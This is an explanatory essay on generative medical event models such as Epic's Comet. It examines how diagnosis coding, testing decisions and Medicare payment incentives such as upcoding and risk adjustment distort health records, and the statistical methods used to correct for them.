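Epic, an American company that makes software for patient records, built the medical event models that were the largest by number of events when they were published. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained three models, called Comet, on records pooled by Epic's customers. The full dataset covered 118 million adults and 115 billion events between 2012 and 2025, and the researchers kept a tenth of the patients for testing. The largest model had 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.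 By February 2026, Epic was calling the models Curiosity (*A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI*, 2026).

Comet's events include diagnosis codes, drug orders, laboratory results, billed procedures, visits and the passage of time. The researchers left out doctors' notes, scans and vital signs such as blood pressure. The model therefore has more measurements than a claims model but fewer than the intensive-care models Pike tested.

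Comet makes predictions by simulating the patient's future. It reads the history up to a given date and assigns a probability to every possible next event. The program draws one event at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats this until the simulated timeline covers, say, two years. It then produces more timelines from the same starting date. If 3 timelines out of 60 contain a code for a heart attack, the predicted risk is 5%. The same 60 timelines can also predict kidney disease or the number of hospital visits, with no further training.

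Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models they trained separately for each of 78 tasks. The table covers most of these tasks, plus a test of exact laboratory values. It shows how often the largest Comet model beat the best task-specific model, measured by AUC for yes-or-no outcomes and by average error for quantities.

| Prediction | What the outcome was | Comet ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Complications in diabetes | Diagnosis codes | 7 of 10 |
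| Complications in high blood pressure | Diagnosis codes | 4 of 10, with 2 ties |
| Complications in high cholesterol | Diagnosis codes | 0 of 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic illness | Diagnosis codes | 4 of 5 |
| First record of a disease | Diagnosis codes | 1 of 6 |
| HbA1c below a threshold | Measured value | 3 of 4 |
| Exact HbA1c and cholesterol levels | Measured values | 0 of 4 |
| Number of visits in a year | Recorded visits | 3 of 3 |
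| Length of a hospital stay | Recorded times | 1 of 1 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Recorded visit | 1 of 1 |

Comet did best at forecasting the use of health care, where the record is the right target. Its AUC for readmission was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best task-specific model. It also beat the competing models on all 18 tests of distinguishing similar diseases of the liver and pancreas or of the joints, but those models were trained on a much wider mix of patients and mostly did little better than guessing.

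Comet probably lost some comparisons for technical reasons. With 60 timelines, the lowest risk above zero that it can predict is 1.7%, and fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each of the six new diseases. Many patients must therefore have tied at zero, which makes a good AUC hard to achieve. Waxler and colleagues suspect that more timelines would help. Comet won on all six diseases under a different measure, which focuses on how many of the highest-ranked patients develop the disease. Comet also sorts each laboratory result into one of ten bands, which loses the exact value. The researchers could not explain why Comet lost on every high-cholesterol task.

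Larger versions did better in every group, although not on every task. The AUC for readmission rose from 0.71 with the smallest model to 0.77 with the largest, while the AUC for a first heart attack stayed at 0.80 at every size. Waxler and colleagues also found that the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next entry, fell predictably as they added parameters and data together. A model can reduce this loss by learning more about disease or about how hospitals record things, and we can't distinguish the two from the loss alone.

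### Codes and measured values in Comet's tests

Of the 61 tasks about disease, 57 had diagnosis codes as the outcome. Even the worsening of kidney disease, which doctors judge largely from blood tests, counted only when somebody entered the code for a later stage. The other four tasks were to predict whether HbA1c would fall below a threshold two to four months after a change of treatment. A laboratory measures HbA1c, so a hospital can't raise it by coding more thoroughly, but someone still has to order the test. Waxler and colleagues could use only 5,608 of their initial 30,000 diabetes cases for these tasks, presumably in large part because the other patients had no result in that period.

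Comet's win on three of the four thresholds is therefore some of the best evidence in the study that a medical event model can learn about the body. But it isn't very strong, because the task-specific models did better on exact values, and patients who return for a blood test on schedule may differ from those who don't.

Many of the coded complications may not have been new. 60% of the diabetes patients had a code for nerve damage within three years, and 39% of those with high cholesterol had one for heart failure in the same period. Waxler and colleagues excluded patients who already had the code when they tested for new diseases, but they describe no such exclusion for complications. Gao and colleagues warn that chronic diagnoses tend to reappear at visit after visit, so a model can score well by copying them forward. If that happened here, Comet's high AUC would partly reflect repeated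 diagnoses. The task-specific models could have done the same, so comparing them with Comet may still be fair.

Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that documentation contains errors, that patients receive some of their care elsewhere, and that outcomes defined by codes don't always match what happened. They required two codes at separate visits before counting a liver or joint disease, to filter out conditions that a doctor had only tested for. They also acknowledge that when Comet flags a disease early, it may be detecting an investigation that the patient's doctors have already begun.

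The researchers assigned patients to training or testing at random, so both groups came from the same hospitals and years. The codes in the test data therefore reflect the same coding habits as those in the training data, and this test cannot detect a reversal like the one between the 20% and 12% patients. Comet receives no entry that names the hospital, but it might be able to infer the hospital's habits from the pattern of medical tests and visits.

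### Larger models trained on claims and routine care

Size helped less consistently in a study of Japanese claims. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, used diagnosis and drug codes for 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. They hid 15% of the entries and trained models of five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to fill them in. Each increase in size lowered the loss. The researchers then trained each model further on up to 1,000 labelled patients to predict two diagnoses (high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease) and two new prescriptions (the blood-pressure drug amlodipine and the nerve-pain drug pregabalin).

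The best models for predicting diagnoses had 32 million or 101 million parameters. For prescriptions, an 11-million-parameter model was best. The largest model took 232 hours to train, compared with 54 for the 11-million-parameter model, and predicted prescriptions no better. Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescribing follows guidelines, which a small model can learn, whereas disease onset depends on biological processes that the data show only in part.

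This would support the optimistic view, since the larger model would have used its extra capacity to learn about the illness rather than the paperwork. But two diagnoses and two drugs are limited evidence, and the results varied between samples of patients. The disease outcomes were also codes, and the dataset had no laboratory values to check them against. A larger model might have been better at predicting who gets the code for kidney disease without being better at predicting whose kidneys fail.

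In the New York study, Gao and colleagues found that a model with 144 million parameters was close to the best for their 1.3 million patients, and that larger models eventually overfitted, learning patterns in the training records that did not recur in other patients. Ma and colleagues had far more data, and found that ReClaim kept improving as it grew to 1.7 billion parameters. A second round of training, aimed at first diagnoses, added 13.8 percentage points to its AUC. Its AUC then averaged 0.76 across 1,208 diseases, compared with 0.69 for Delphi and 0.66 for LightGBM.

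Ma and colleagues also tested ReClaim outside its training data. On claims from 2023 onwards its average AUC was 0.68, a substantial drop, although LightGBM's fell to 0.50. On hospital records from two other sources ReClaim scored 0.73 and 0.70. If claims reflected only the habits of billing departments, a model trained on them should have scored lower on hospital records. But American hospitals use the same diagnosis codes in their records as in their claims, so some coding habits could have carried over along with the knowledge of disease.

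Another of their results supports the optimistic view more directly. Researchers who compare two treatments using existing records have to adjust for differences between the patients who received each one. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for these using ReClaim's summaries of patients' histories, the systematic bias was on average 72% smaller than with Delphi's summaries. This suggests that the entries together captured real differences between the patients, though the result comes from a single case study.

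The clearest test of what carries over used outcomes other than diagnosis codes. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data from the first 24 hours of hospital stays in Boston, including laboratory results and vital signs, then applied it in Chicago.

| Outcome | AUC in Boston | AUC in Chicago | AUC in Chicago after local training |
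|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later move to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later use of a ventilator | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

The model predicted death as well in Chicago as in Boston. Its predictions of intensive care and ventilation became much worse, but further training on about 7,000 Chicago admissions recovered most of the loss. Burkhart and colleagues point out that hospitals document death clearly everywhere, while the other two outcomes depend more on local policy and on how many beds are free. The Chicago records also date from the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed both the patients and the rules for treating them, and the study can't separate the effects of these two changes. The local training did not improve predictions of death, which fits the idea that it mainly taught the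 model when Chicago's doctors used intensive care and ventilators.

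## The case for modelling how the record was made

Further training in Chicago adapted the Boston model to local habits without anyone having to measure them. Supporters of the third view think developers should measure those habits and build the results into the model. Epidemiologists have done this for decades, and the simplest version needs only the formula for a coded rate.

### Correcting a coded rate

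If r is the share of people who are ill, the share who carry the code is f + (s − f) · r. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

true rate = (coded rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 15.2% had the code after the payment change, when s was 80% and f was 8%. The formula then gives the true rate:

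(15.2 − 8) / (80 − 8) = 7.2 / 72 = 10%.

An analyst who had measured s and f before the payment change would use 60% and 2% instead:

(15.2 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 13.2 / 58 = 22.8%.

This is worse than making no correction, because the uncorrected 15.2% was closer to the truth. A correction stops being valid when incentives change, and the codes alone don't show that this has happened. Other changes can have the same effect. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coding practices may shift when hospitals move from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth.

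The formula also works on individual predictions if each place has its own s and f. The clinic patient with an 8.8% chance of a code gets a corrected risk of (8.8 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 20%, and the hospital patient with a 16.6% chance gets (16.6 − 8) / (80 − 8) = 12%, which puts the two back in the right order. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, also advise using separate values for each group when accuracy differs between groups.

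Small errors in s and f can change the corrected rate a great deal. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had tried the test on 221 people with HIV and 32 people without it. The test missed 13 of the people with HIV and wrongly flagged one of those without it. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the group of 32. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if the test had flagged none of them, and below zero if it had flagged two.

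This is harder for rare diseases. If one person in 1,000 is ill, a false-coding rate of 0.2% produces about two false codes for every true case. Measuring so small a rate takes a very large validation study, according to *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies*. Researchers have still used the formula to adjust whooping cough rates from five European databases.

### Checking a sample of charts

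Researchers usually estimate s and f by chart review, in which clinicians read some patients' charts and decide who had the illness. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this when the illness is uncommon. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the codes flag, which shows how many flags are correct. They then read a random sample of the other charts and scale up the number of missed cases they find.

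Tang and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer patients at Duke University's hospitals, using an algorithm that infers from codes whether the cancer has returned. Reviewers had read every chart, so the researchers knew which patients had a recurrence. Among 2,503 patients with three years of follow-up, the algorithm flagged about 136, of whom 68 had a recurrence. It missed 40 recurrences among the remaining 2,367 patients, so its sensitivity was 63%.

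Suppose the reviewers had read only 125 of those 2,367 charts. On average they would have found about two missed cases. Each chart in the sample stands for about 19 patients, so two missed cases imply 38 in total and a sensitivity of 68 / (68 + 38) = 64%. An analyst who forgot to scale up would have calculated 68 / (68 + 2) = 97%. The estimate also depends heavily on chance. One missed case in the sample would have implied a sensitivity of 78%, and four would have implied 47%. Tang and colleagues drew 500 such samples, and 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

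The reviewed charts can then help correct an analysis of all the patients. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) combines a small reviewed sample with error-prone computed diagnoses for everyone. Its estimates were more precise than those from the reviewed charts alone, but the improvement depended on the quality of the computed diagnoses and the number of charts reviewed.

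### Separating a test from its result

Chart review is less useful if the doctor never ordered the test that would have settled the question. Suppose doctors test 20% of a group of patients for a blocked artery, and 30% of the tests are positive. A model trained on recorded blockages learns a rate of 6% (30% of 20%). Its developers could instead use one variable for whether the patient had the test and another for the result. This separates the doctors' decisions from the state of the arteries, but only for the patients who had the test. The true rate in the whole group could be anything from 6%, if none of the untested patients has a blockage, to 86%, if they all do.

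A model trained only on tested patients can fail badly on untested ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, they predicted death or a serious heart problem within 30 days with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

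Schubert and colleagues attribute this to blockages that don't show up on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 50 of them have a blockage. Doctors test 30 of the 50 because of their symptoms or blood results, along with 50 of the 950 others. Of the 80 tested patients, 37.5% have a blockage, compared with 2.2% of the 920 untested. Suppose doctors also test everyone with an abnormal ECG and find a blockage in 25% of them. A model trained only on tested patients will predict a higher risk of blockage for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one.

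When the researchers trained models on three kinds of heart attack instead, the AUCs among untested patients were 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. These results mostly fit their explanation, although one of the three kinds of heart attack can also occur with a normal ECG.

A common remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In a simulation, this worked when the weights reflected everything that had influenced the doctors' decisions, but not when they reflected only the ECG. Modelling the decision to test may therefore not be enough if the developers don't know what the decision was based on.

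### The heart-attack study

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a 2019 working paper that became their 2022 journal article, Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied untested patients without guessing what their test results would have been. They used records of 246,265 emergency department visits at a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery after only 2.9% of the visits, using either catheterisation or a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then received bypass surgery or a stent, a tube that holds the artery open. By this measure, 14.6% of tested patients were positive.

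Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict a positive test from information available when the patient arrived, then checked it on patients kept out of the training data. They used the model to identify groups of patients whom doctors might be testing too much or too little. To find out whether the doctors had been wrong, they looked at what happened to those patients.

This was fairly easy for over-testing, because tested patients have results. Only 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life saved, within the commonly used limit of $150,000. But the figure for the lowest-risk fifth was $1.35 million, and 62% of all tests exceeded the limit.

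Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group, but they had information that the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced ten times as many positive results as the hospital found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECGs to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

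Mullainathan and Obermeyer replaced untested patients' missing test results with events they could observe in the 30 days after each visit: deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a heart attack. They explain in their 2021 appendix that hospitals have an incentive to upcode heart attacks, so they accepted a heart-attack code only if a troponin result confirmed it. They took deaths from Social Security data, which include people who died outside hospital. Clinical guidelines treat an event rate above 2% as a reason to test. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 8.3% in the top two of ten risk groups.

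Some of these patients may have been too frail for treatment, in which case a test would have been pointless. But a doctor who suspects a heart problem will order an ECG even for a frail patient, because it is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk untested patients who had no ECG, the event rate was still 4.3%. Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in some of them.

More direct evidence came from differences between shifts. The nurses who first assess patients influence whether a doctor orders a test, and patients don't choose which nurses are on duty. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts with high and low testing rates, after adjusting for the time of arrival and the patient's predicted risk. On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better, but among the highest-risk fifth, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on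 the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

To attribute this difference to testing, we have to assume that high-testing shifts don't receive healthier patients and that they affect survival only through testing. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts, which supports the first assumption. For the second, the researchers argue that better care overall would have helped low-risk patients too, and they found no sign of this. But an alert nurse might also get high-risk patients onto a heart monitor sooner, which could save lives without extra testing.

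The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In one of the study's examples, a high-risk patient had a 19.9% chance of a test on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance on the lowest. If a gap of about three points in testing reduced mortality by 2.5 points, most of the extra tests would have saved a life. Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that their measure understates how much shifts vary, and they also estimate a testing rate of 32.3% on the highest quarter of shifts, compared with an average of 18.1%. A wider gap would make the effect more believable, but I would still be more confident in its direction than in its size.

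Even if both assumptions hold, the comparison covers only patients whom some shifts would test and others would not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say they can conclude nothing about patients whom no shift would test. They estimate that doctors should test between 15.6% and 99.5% more patients than they do now, depending on which patients are assumed to benefit.

The two researchers also found over-testing and under-testing in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients. But the claims contained no troponin results or arrival times, so the researchers could not confirm the heart-attack codes or compare shifts. The standard procedure codes also change every year, which made the same hospital's testing rate appear to jump, and the researchers had to compile 106 codes for stress tests and 59 for catheterisation to identify who had been tested.

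### Models of coders and billers

Other researchers model the people who write the codes. In *Disease phenotyping using deep learning*, Rashidian, Hajagos and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether a hospital's coders would record diabetes, based on laboratory results, drugs and earlier codes. Three physicians reviewed a sample of cases in which the network and the coders disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the network. Among the network's most confident predictions, they agreed with it in 35 of 40 cases. The researchers estimated that 9.07% of hospital stays were miscoded for diabetes, with the code missing from 5.68% and wrongly present in 3.39%.

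A larger study of five hospitals, Rashidian, Abell-Hart and colleagues' *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement* (2020), had a similar result. Physicians agreed with the model in 52 of 64 disputed cases. A model trained on coders' decisions can correct their mistakes when those mistakes are scattered, but not when the coders all make the same one. If most patients with high blood sugar and a diabetes drug have the code, a similar patient without it stands out. The 2020 review also favoured the model, because the physicians saw only the data the model had used. Coders can read the doctors' notes, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been correct.

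A model of coders can also include their incentives. According to *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, a hospital loses revenue when it misses a code, but an unjustified code carries a penalty of three times what it earned and a risk of prosecution. Leaving prosecution aside, and assuming the hospital keeps the original payment, an unjustified code is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. A model that included this chance could help predict how f would change if insurers audited more claims, before the old correction failed.

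Software that predicts codes can change how a hospital codes. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* found that 34% of admissions lacked a code that the patient's data supported, and estimated the unbilled revenue at $22.7 million in one year. A hospital that starts using such software will have a higher s, and possibly a higher f, so researchers will have to remeasure both.

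Insurers have the opposite interest, in finding hospitals that bill too much. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, ranked 2,207 hospitals by how suspicious their 2017 Medicare claims looked. They had no labelled examples of fraud to train on, so they combined three kinds of evidence:

- unusual patterns of diagnosis and procedure codes
- more expensive billing groups than at hospitals with similar patients or services
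- higher spending than patients' medical histories would predict.

As an example of the second, suppose a hospital puts 60% of its patients in a $10,000 group and the rest in a $6,000 group, while similar hospitals put only 40% in the $10,000 group. Its average per stay is then $800 higher than theirs, which is 20% of the $4,000 difference between the groups.

The US Department of Justice had named 21 of the 50 most suspicious hospitals in press releases about Medicare cases, compared with about one in 12 hospitals overall. This is good evidence that the ranking finds something real, but the result was weaker when Shekhar and colleagues used only claims that began in an emergency room, where patients have less choice of hospital. The top 50 then contained just 1.4 times as many named hospitals as a random selection would. They also acknowledge that comparing hospitals with each other cannot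 reveal a fraud that all of them commit. Patients' medical histories come from claims too, so a hospital that has upcoded the same patients for years may have made its current bills look normal.

### Limits of correction

All of these methods need some evidence from outside the codes, which can be expensive to collect. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes a study of 1,000 patients that had funding to check the charts of only 100. Validation results may also not apply elsewhere. The breast cancer algorithm that Tang and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 74.7% and a positive predictive value of 86.8% in its original validation study, but 63% and 50% at Duke for recurrence within three years. The two studies followed patients for different lengths of time, which may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who relied on the published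 values would have misjudged the algorithm's accuracy at Duke.

A more basic objection is that charts are written partly for payers. Tang and colleagues assume that chart review is always right. But the specialists who prompt doctors for codable wording shape the chart as well as the code, so both can contain the same mistake. In the group of 1,000 people after the payment change, 72 well people carried the code. If the charts of 36 of them also support the diagnosis, reviewers will count 136 people as ill instead of 100, and will calculate an s of 85.3% and an f of 4.2%. The formula then gives a rate of 13.6%, which matches the charts but is higher than the true rate of 10%. Measured outcomes such as troponin results and deaths are less exposed to this problem, but many illnesses have no such measure.

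Some activity leaves no records to base a correction on. If people in some group never see a doctor about an illness, both s and f are zero for them, and the formula requires dividing by zero. Researchers could find these people only outside the records, for instance by testing a random sample of the population. Even that would not help in other cases, such as when doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient, because nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, relies on experts' guesses for patients whose outcome is uncertain for this reason, and acknowledges that the guesses are imperfect.

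## How payment rules change medical records

The three views differ first on how much payment distorts a medical record. Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, which has changed its prices several times. Medicare also covers similar people under two sets of payment rules, only one of which strongly rewards a full list of diagnoses.

More severe codes may simply describe sicker patients. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers need to compare cases where payment differs for reasons unrelated to the patients' health.

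### Hospital prices

Medicare sets a price for each diagnosis-related group that doesn't depend on what the hospital spends, so a hospital can earn more from the same patient by coding the stay into a better-paid group.

Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied pneumonia and respiratory infections, two groups that doctors often find hard to tell apart. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

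The differences between owners are the evidence for upcoding. An ageing population or a run of bad winters would have affected every hospital, and there is no obvious reason it would have affected the converted ones most. After 1996, upcoding dropped significantly in response to lawsuits and bad publicity, which could change how hospitals coded lung infections but not how severe the infections were. Still, the converted hospitals may also have attracted different patients. The comparison also can't show how much of the 10-point rise at non-profit hospitals came from coding, though some of it probably did. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that non-profit hospitals surrounded by for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as those competitors.

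*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) had a cleaner test. About 40% of the payment groups came in pairs. For an irregular heartbeat, for example, the better-paid group covered patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and the lower-paid group covered younger patients without complications. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule because patients without complications seemed to cost about the same at any age. It then recalculated the prices, which on average rose by 11% for the better-paid group in each pair and fell by 6% for the lower-paid one.

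Suppose hospitals had received $5,000 for a patient in the better-paid group and $3,000 for one in the other. They would now receive $5,550 and $2,820, so the extra payment for recording a complication in a 60-year-old would rise from $2,000 to $2,730. For a 75-year-old it would rise from nothing to $2,730, because until then age alone had put the patient in the better-paid group. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) estimate that the opportunity was worth five or more percentage points of a hospital's operating margin.

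In a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals coded more patients into the groups whose prices had risen, and that the shift was larger where the price gap within a pair of groups had widened more. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the working paper, this earned hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Illness could explain the pattern only if patients had become sicker in just those conditions where Medicare had raised the payment. Dafny also found little change in admissions, length of stay, amount of surgery or deaths in the affected groups.

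### What one diagnosis is worth to an insurer

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they carry out, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the cover, and the government pays them a base amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score. The score is based on the member's age, sex and other characteristics, and on the diagnoses recorded in the previous year. This system, called risk adjustment, is meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people.

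The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent body that advises Congress, gives an example from 2022 in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). For an 80-year-old man who was not on Medicaid, the insurer received $6,726 a year for his age and sex and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, or $8,010 in total. If a doctor also recorded vascular disease, the payment rose 45% to $11,630. The insurer received the extra $3,620 whether or not anyone treated the vascular disease.

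The formula behind the risk score is a model trained on administrative records. Medicare fits it to claims from the traditional programme to estimate how much each diagnosis adds to a person's costs, then applies it to Medicare Advantage members, whose diagnoses are recorded differently. This works only if these members are as healthy as people in traditional Medicare with the same diagnoses, which *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* calls the core assumption. If insurers search harder for diagnoses, they will find milder cases, and the formula will overestimate those members' costs.

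Missing codes in the traditional programme make this worse. When a doctor treats a patient's kidney disease but doesn't code it, the formula attributes the cost to the patient's other diagnoses or to age. The formula then overestimates the cost of those factors, and Medicare overpays for them in Medicare Advantage.

### Separating coding from sicker members

Insurers with high risk scores may have sicker members, or they may record more about equally sick ones. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) separates these explanations by looking at whole counties instead of individual insurers.

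In a hypothetical county of ten people, all in traditional Medicare, five have a risk score of 0.8 and five have a score of 1.2, so the county's average is 1.0. Two of the healthier people then switch to Medicare Advantage. The average in traditional Medicare rises to 1.05 and the average in Medicare Advantage is 0.8, but the county's average is still 1.0 because switching alone doesn't change anyone's score. If the new insurer's coding raises the two switchers' scores by 10%, however, the county's average rises to 1.016. A county average that rises as people switch is therefore a sign of coding, no matter who switches.

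Enrolment in Medicare Advantage grew quickly after 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton found that when the share of a county's Medicare population in Medicare Advantage rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average risk score rose by 0.64 points. This implies that insurers' coding raised a member's score by 6.4% in the first year. The increase reached 8.7% by the second year, and it was 16% for insurers owned by doctors or hospitals. They calculate that a county's average risk score would also rise by 6.4% if 39% of its Medicare population developed diabetes.

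The method assumes that health did not happen to worsen in the counties where enrolment grew fastest. A risk score uses the previous year's diagnoses, so coding should affect it only after a delay. The researchers used this delay in their analysis, which makes the assumption less likely to be a problem. They also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and moved from ordinary commercial insurance to Medicare. The difference in coding between those who later chose Medicare Advantage and those who later chose the traditional programme had been stable for years, but it jumped once they joined Medicare.

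Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from extra check-ups that patients value to fraud. Their 6.4% figure therefore measures coding intensity, meaning the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for people of equal health. It doesn't measure what share of the extra diagnoses were false.

### Current estimates for Medicare Advantage

MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will pay $76 billion (14%) more for Medicare Advantage members than it would if they were in the traditional programme. It projects that favourable selection will add $57 billion and coding $22 billion. Without those two effects, Medicare Advantage would cost about $3 billion less than the traditional programme.

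Favourable selection means that people who join a private Medicare plan cost less than their risk scores predict, even before an insurer has recorded any of their diagnoses. Two people with the same diagnoses have the same score, but one may see a doctor every month while the other avoids doctors. MedPAC estimates selection mainly from the records of people who later switched to a private plan, covering their years in traditional Medicare, when no insurer could have influenced their codes. It estimates that in 2023 private plan members would have cost traditional Medicare 91% of what their scores predicted, so payments based on the scores were about 10% too high (100 / 91 = 1.10). If that is right, the diagnoses would leave out something important about people's use of care even if everyone coded in the same way.

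The selection estimate is disputed. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* reached a different figure and examined whether people who switch into Medicare Advantage differ from other members in ways MedPAC does not account for.

To measure how coding affects risk scores, MedPAC compares people in Medicare Advantage with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status (whether they live in a nursing home, for example). It projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be 10% higher in 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cuts all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. This leaves them about 4% too high.

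The comparison treats any remaining difference in health as a difference in coding, a limitation that MedPAC (2026) acknowledges on a conference poster. Adding more characteristics had little effect on the result. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* instead used death rates to infer how intensively each plan coded. Insurers can add diagnoses but not deaths, so a plan whose members have high scores without a similarly high death rate is probably recording more diagnoses. By this method, coding raised scores by an average of 8.4% in 2014.

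Studies that measure illness directly provide stronger evidence. MedPAC describes one by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory results and medical records. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in the traditional programme, after adjustment for age and sex. But another study that MedPAC cites found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. Oseran and colleagues did find that diabetes was more common among Medicare Advantage members, so reporting practices don't explain all of the difference in recorded illness.

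Even for diabetes, the severity codes were less reliable than the diagnosis. MedPAC found earlier that insurers coded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. CMS has since set the same payment for all the diabetes categories. This kind of coding would have little effect on a model that uses only whether someone has diabetes, but it could cause large errors in a model of the complications.

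### Differences between insurers

Coding intensity varies widely around the average of 10% or 14%. Among the ten largest Medicare Advantage organisations in 2024, it ranged from about 8% below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. CMS cuts every insurer's scores by the same percentage, so insurers that code sparingly lose money and the most intensive coders keep much of their gain. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covered 193 insurers and, according to AJMC (2025), found that UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that differential coding generated in 2021, while Kaiser Permanente's risk scores were below the industry average.

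Insurers can raise scores without waiting for a doctor to submit a code. In a chart review, their staff or contractors read members' charts for diagnoses that were never submitted on a claim. In a health risk assessment, a clinician reviews a member's conditions at an annual check-up or a home visit. MedPAC found 9.0 million payment-related diagnoses in 2022 that came only from chart reviews and 5.7 million that came only from health risk assessments. There was no other sign that anyone had treated these conditions that year. Together, the two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of the coding difference. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* estimates that chart reviews increase the payment for one member in six.

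Many of these diagnoses may be correct, since doctors in traditional Medicare leave a lot out. But several lawsuits allege that insurers use the reviews to find missing codes, not to check the ones they have already submitted. Such a review raises the sensitivity s but cannot lower the false-coding rate f, because it never removes a code.

### The lower CMS estimate

In January 2026, Albanese and three colleagues from CMS published a much smaller estimate of coding intensity. According to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026), they put the part that CMS had not already corrected at only 1.5 to 2 percentage points, compared with MedPAC's 4%.

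The two estimates use the same method but refer to different years. In 2024 CMS began to phase in a new risk formula, version 28, which drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily use to raise payments. Albanese and colleagues used the new formula to score diagnoses from 2022, when the old one was still in force. MedPAC projected the coding difference to 2026, including growth since 2022. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) considers the two results generally consistent. One of its two authors is a former vice chair of MedPAC, but Adler and colleagues, writing independently, describe the CMS calculation the same way.

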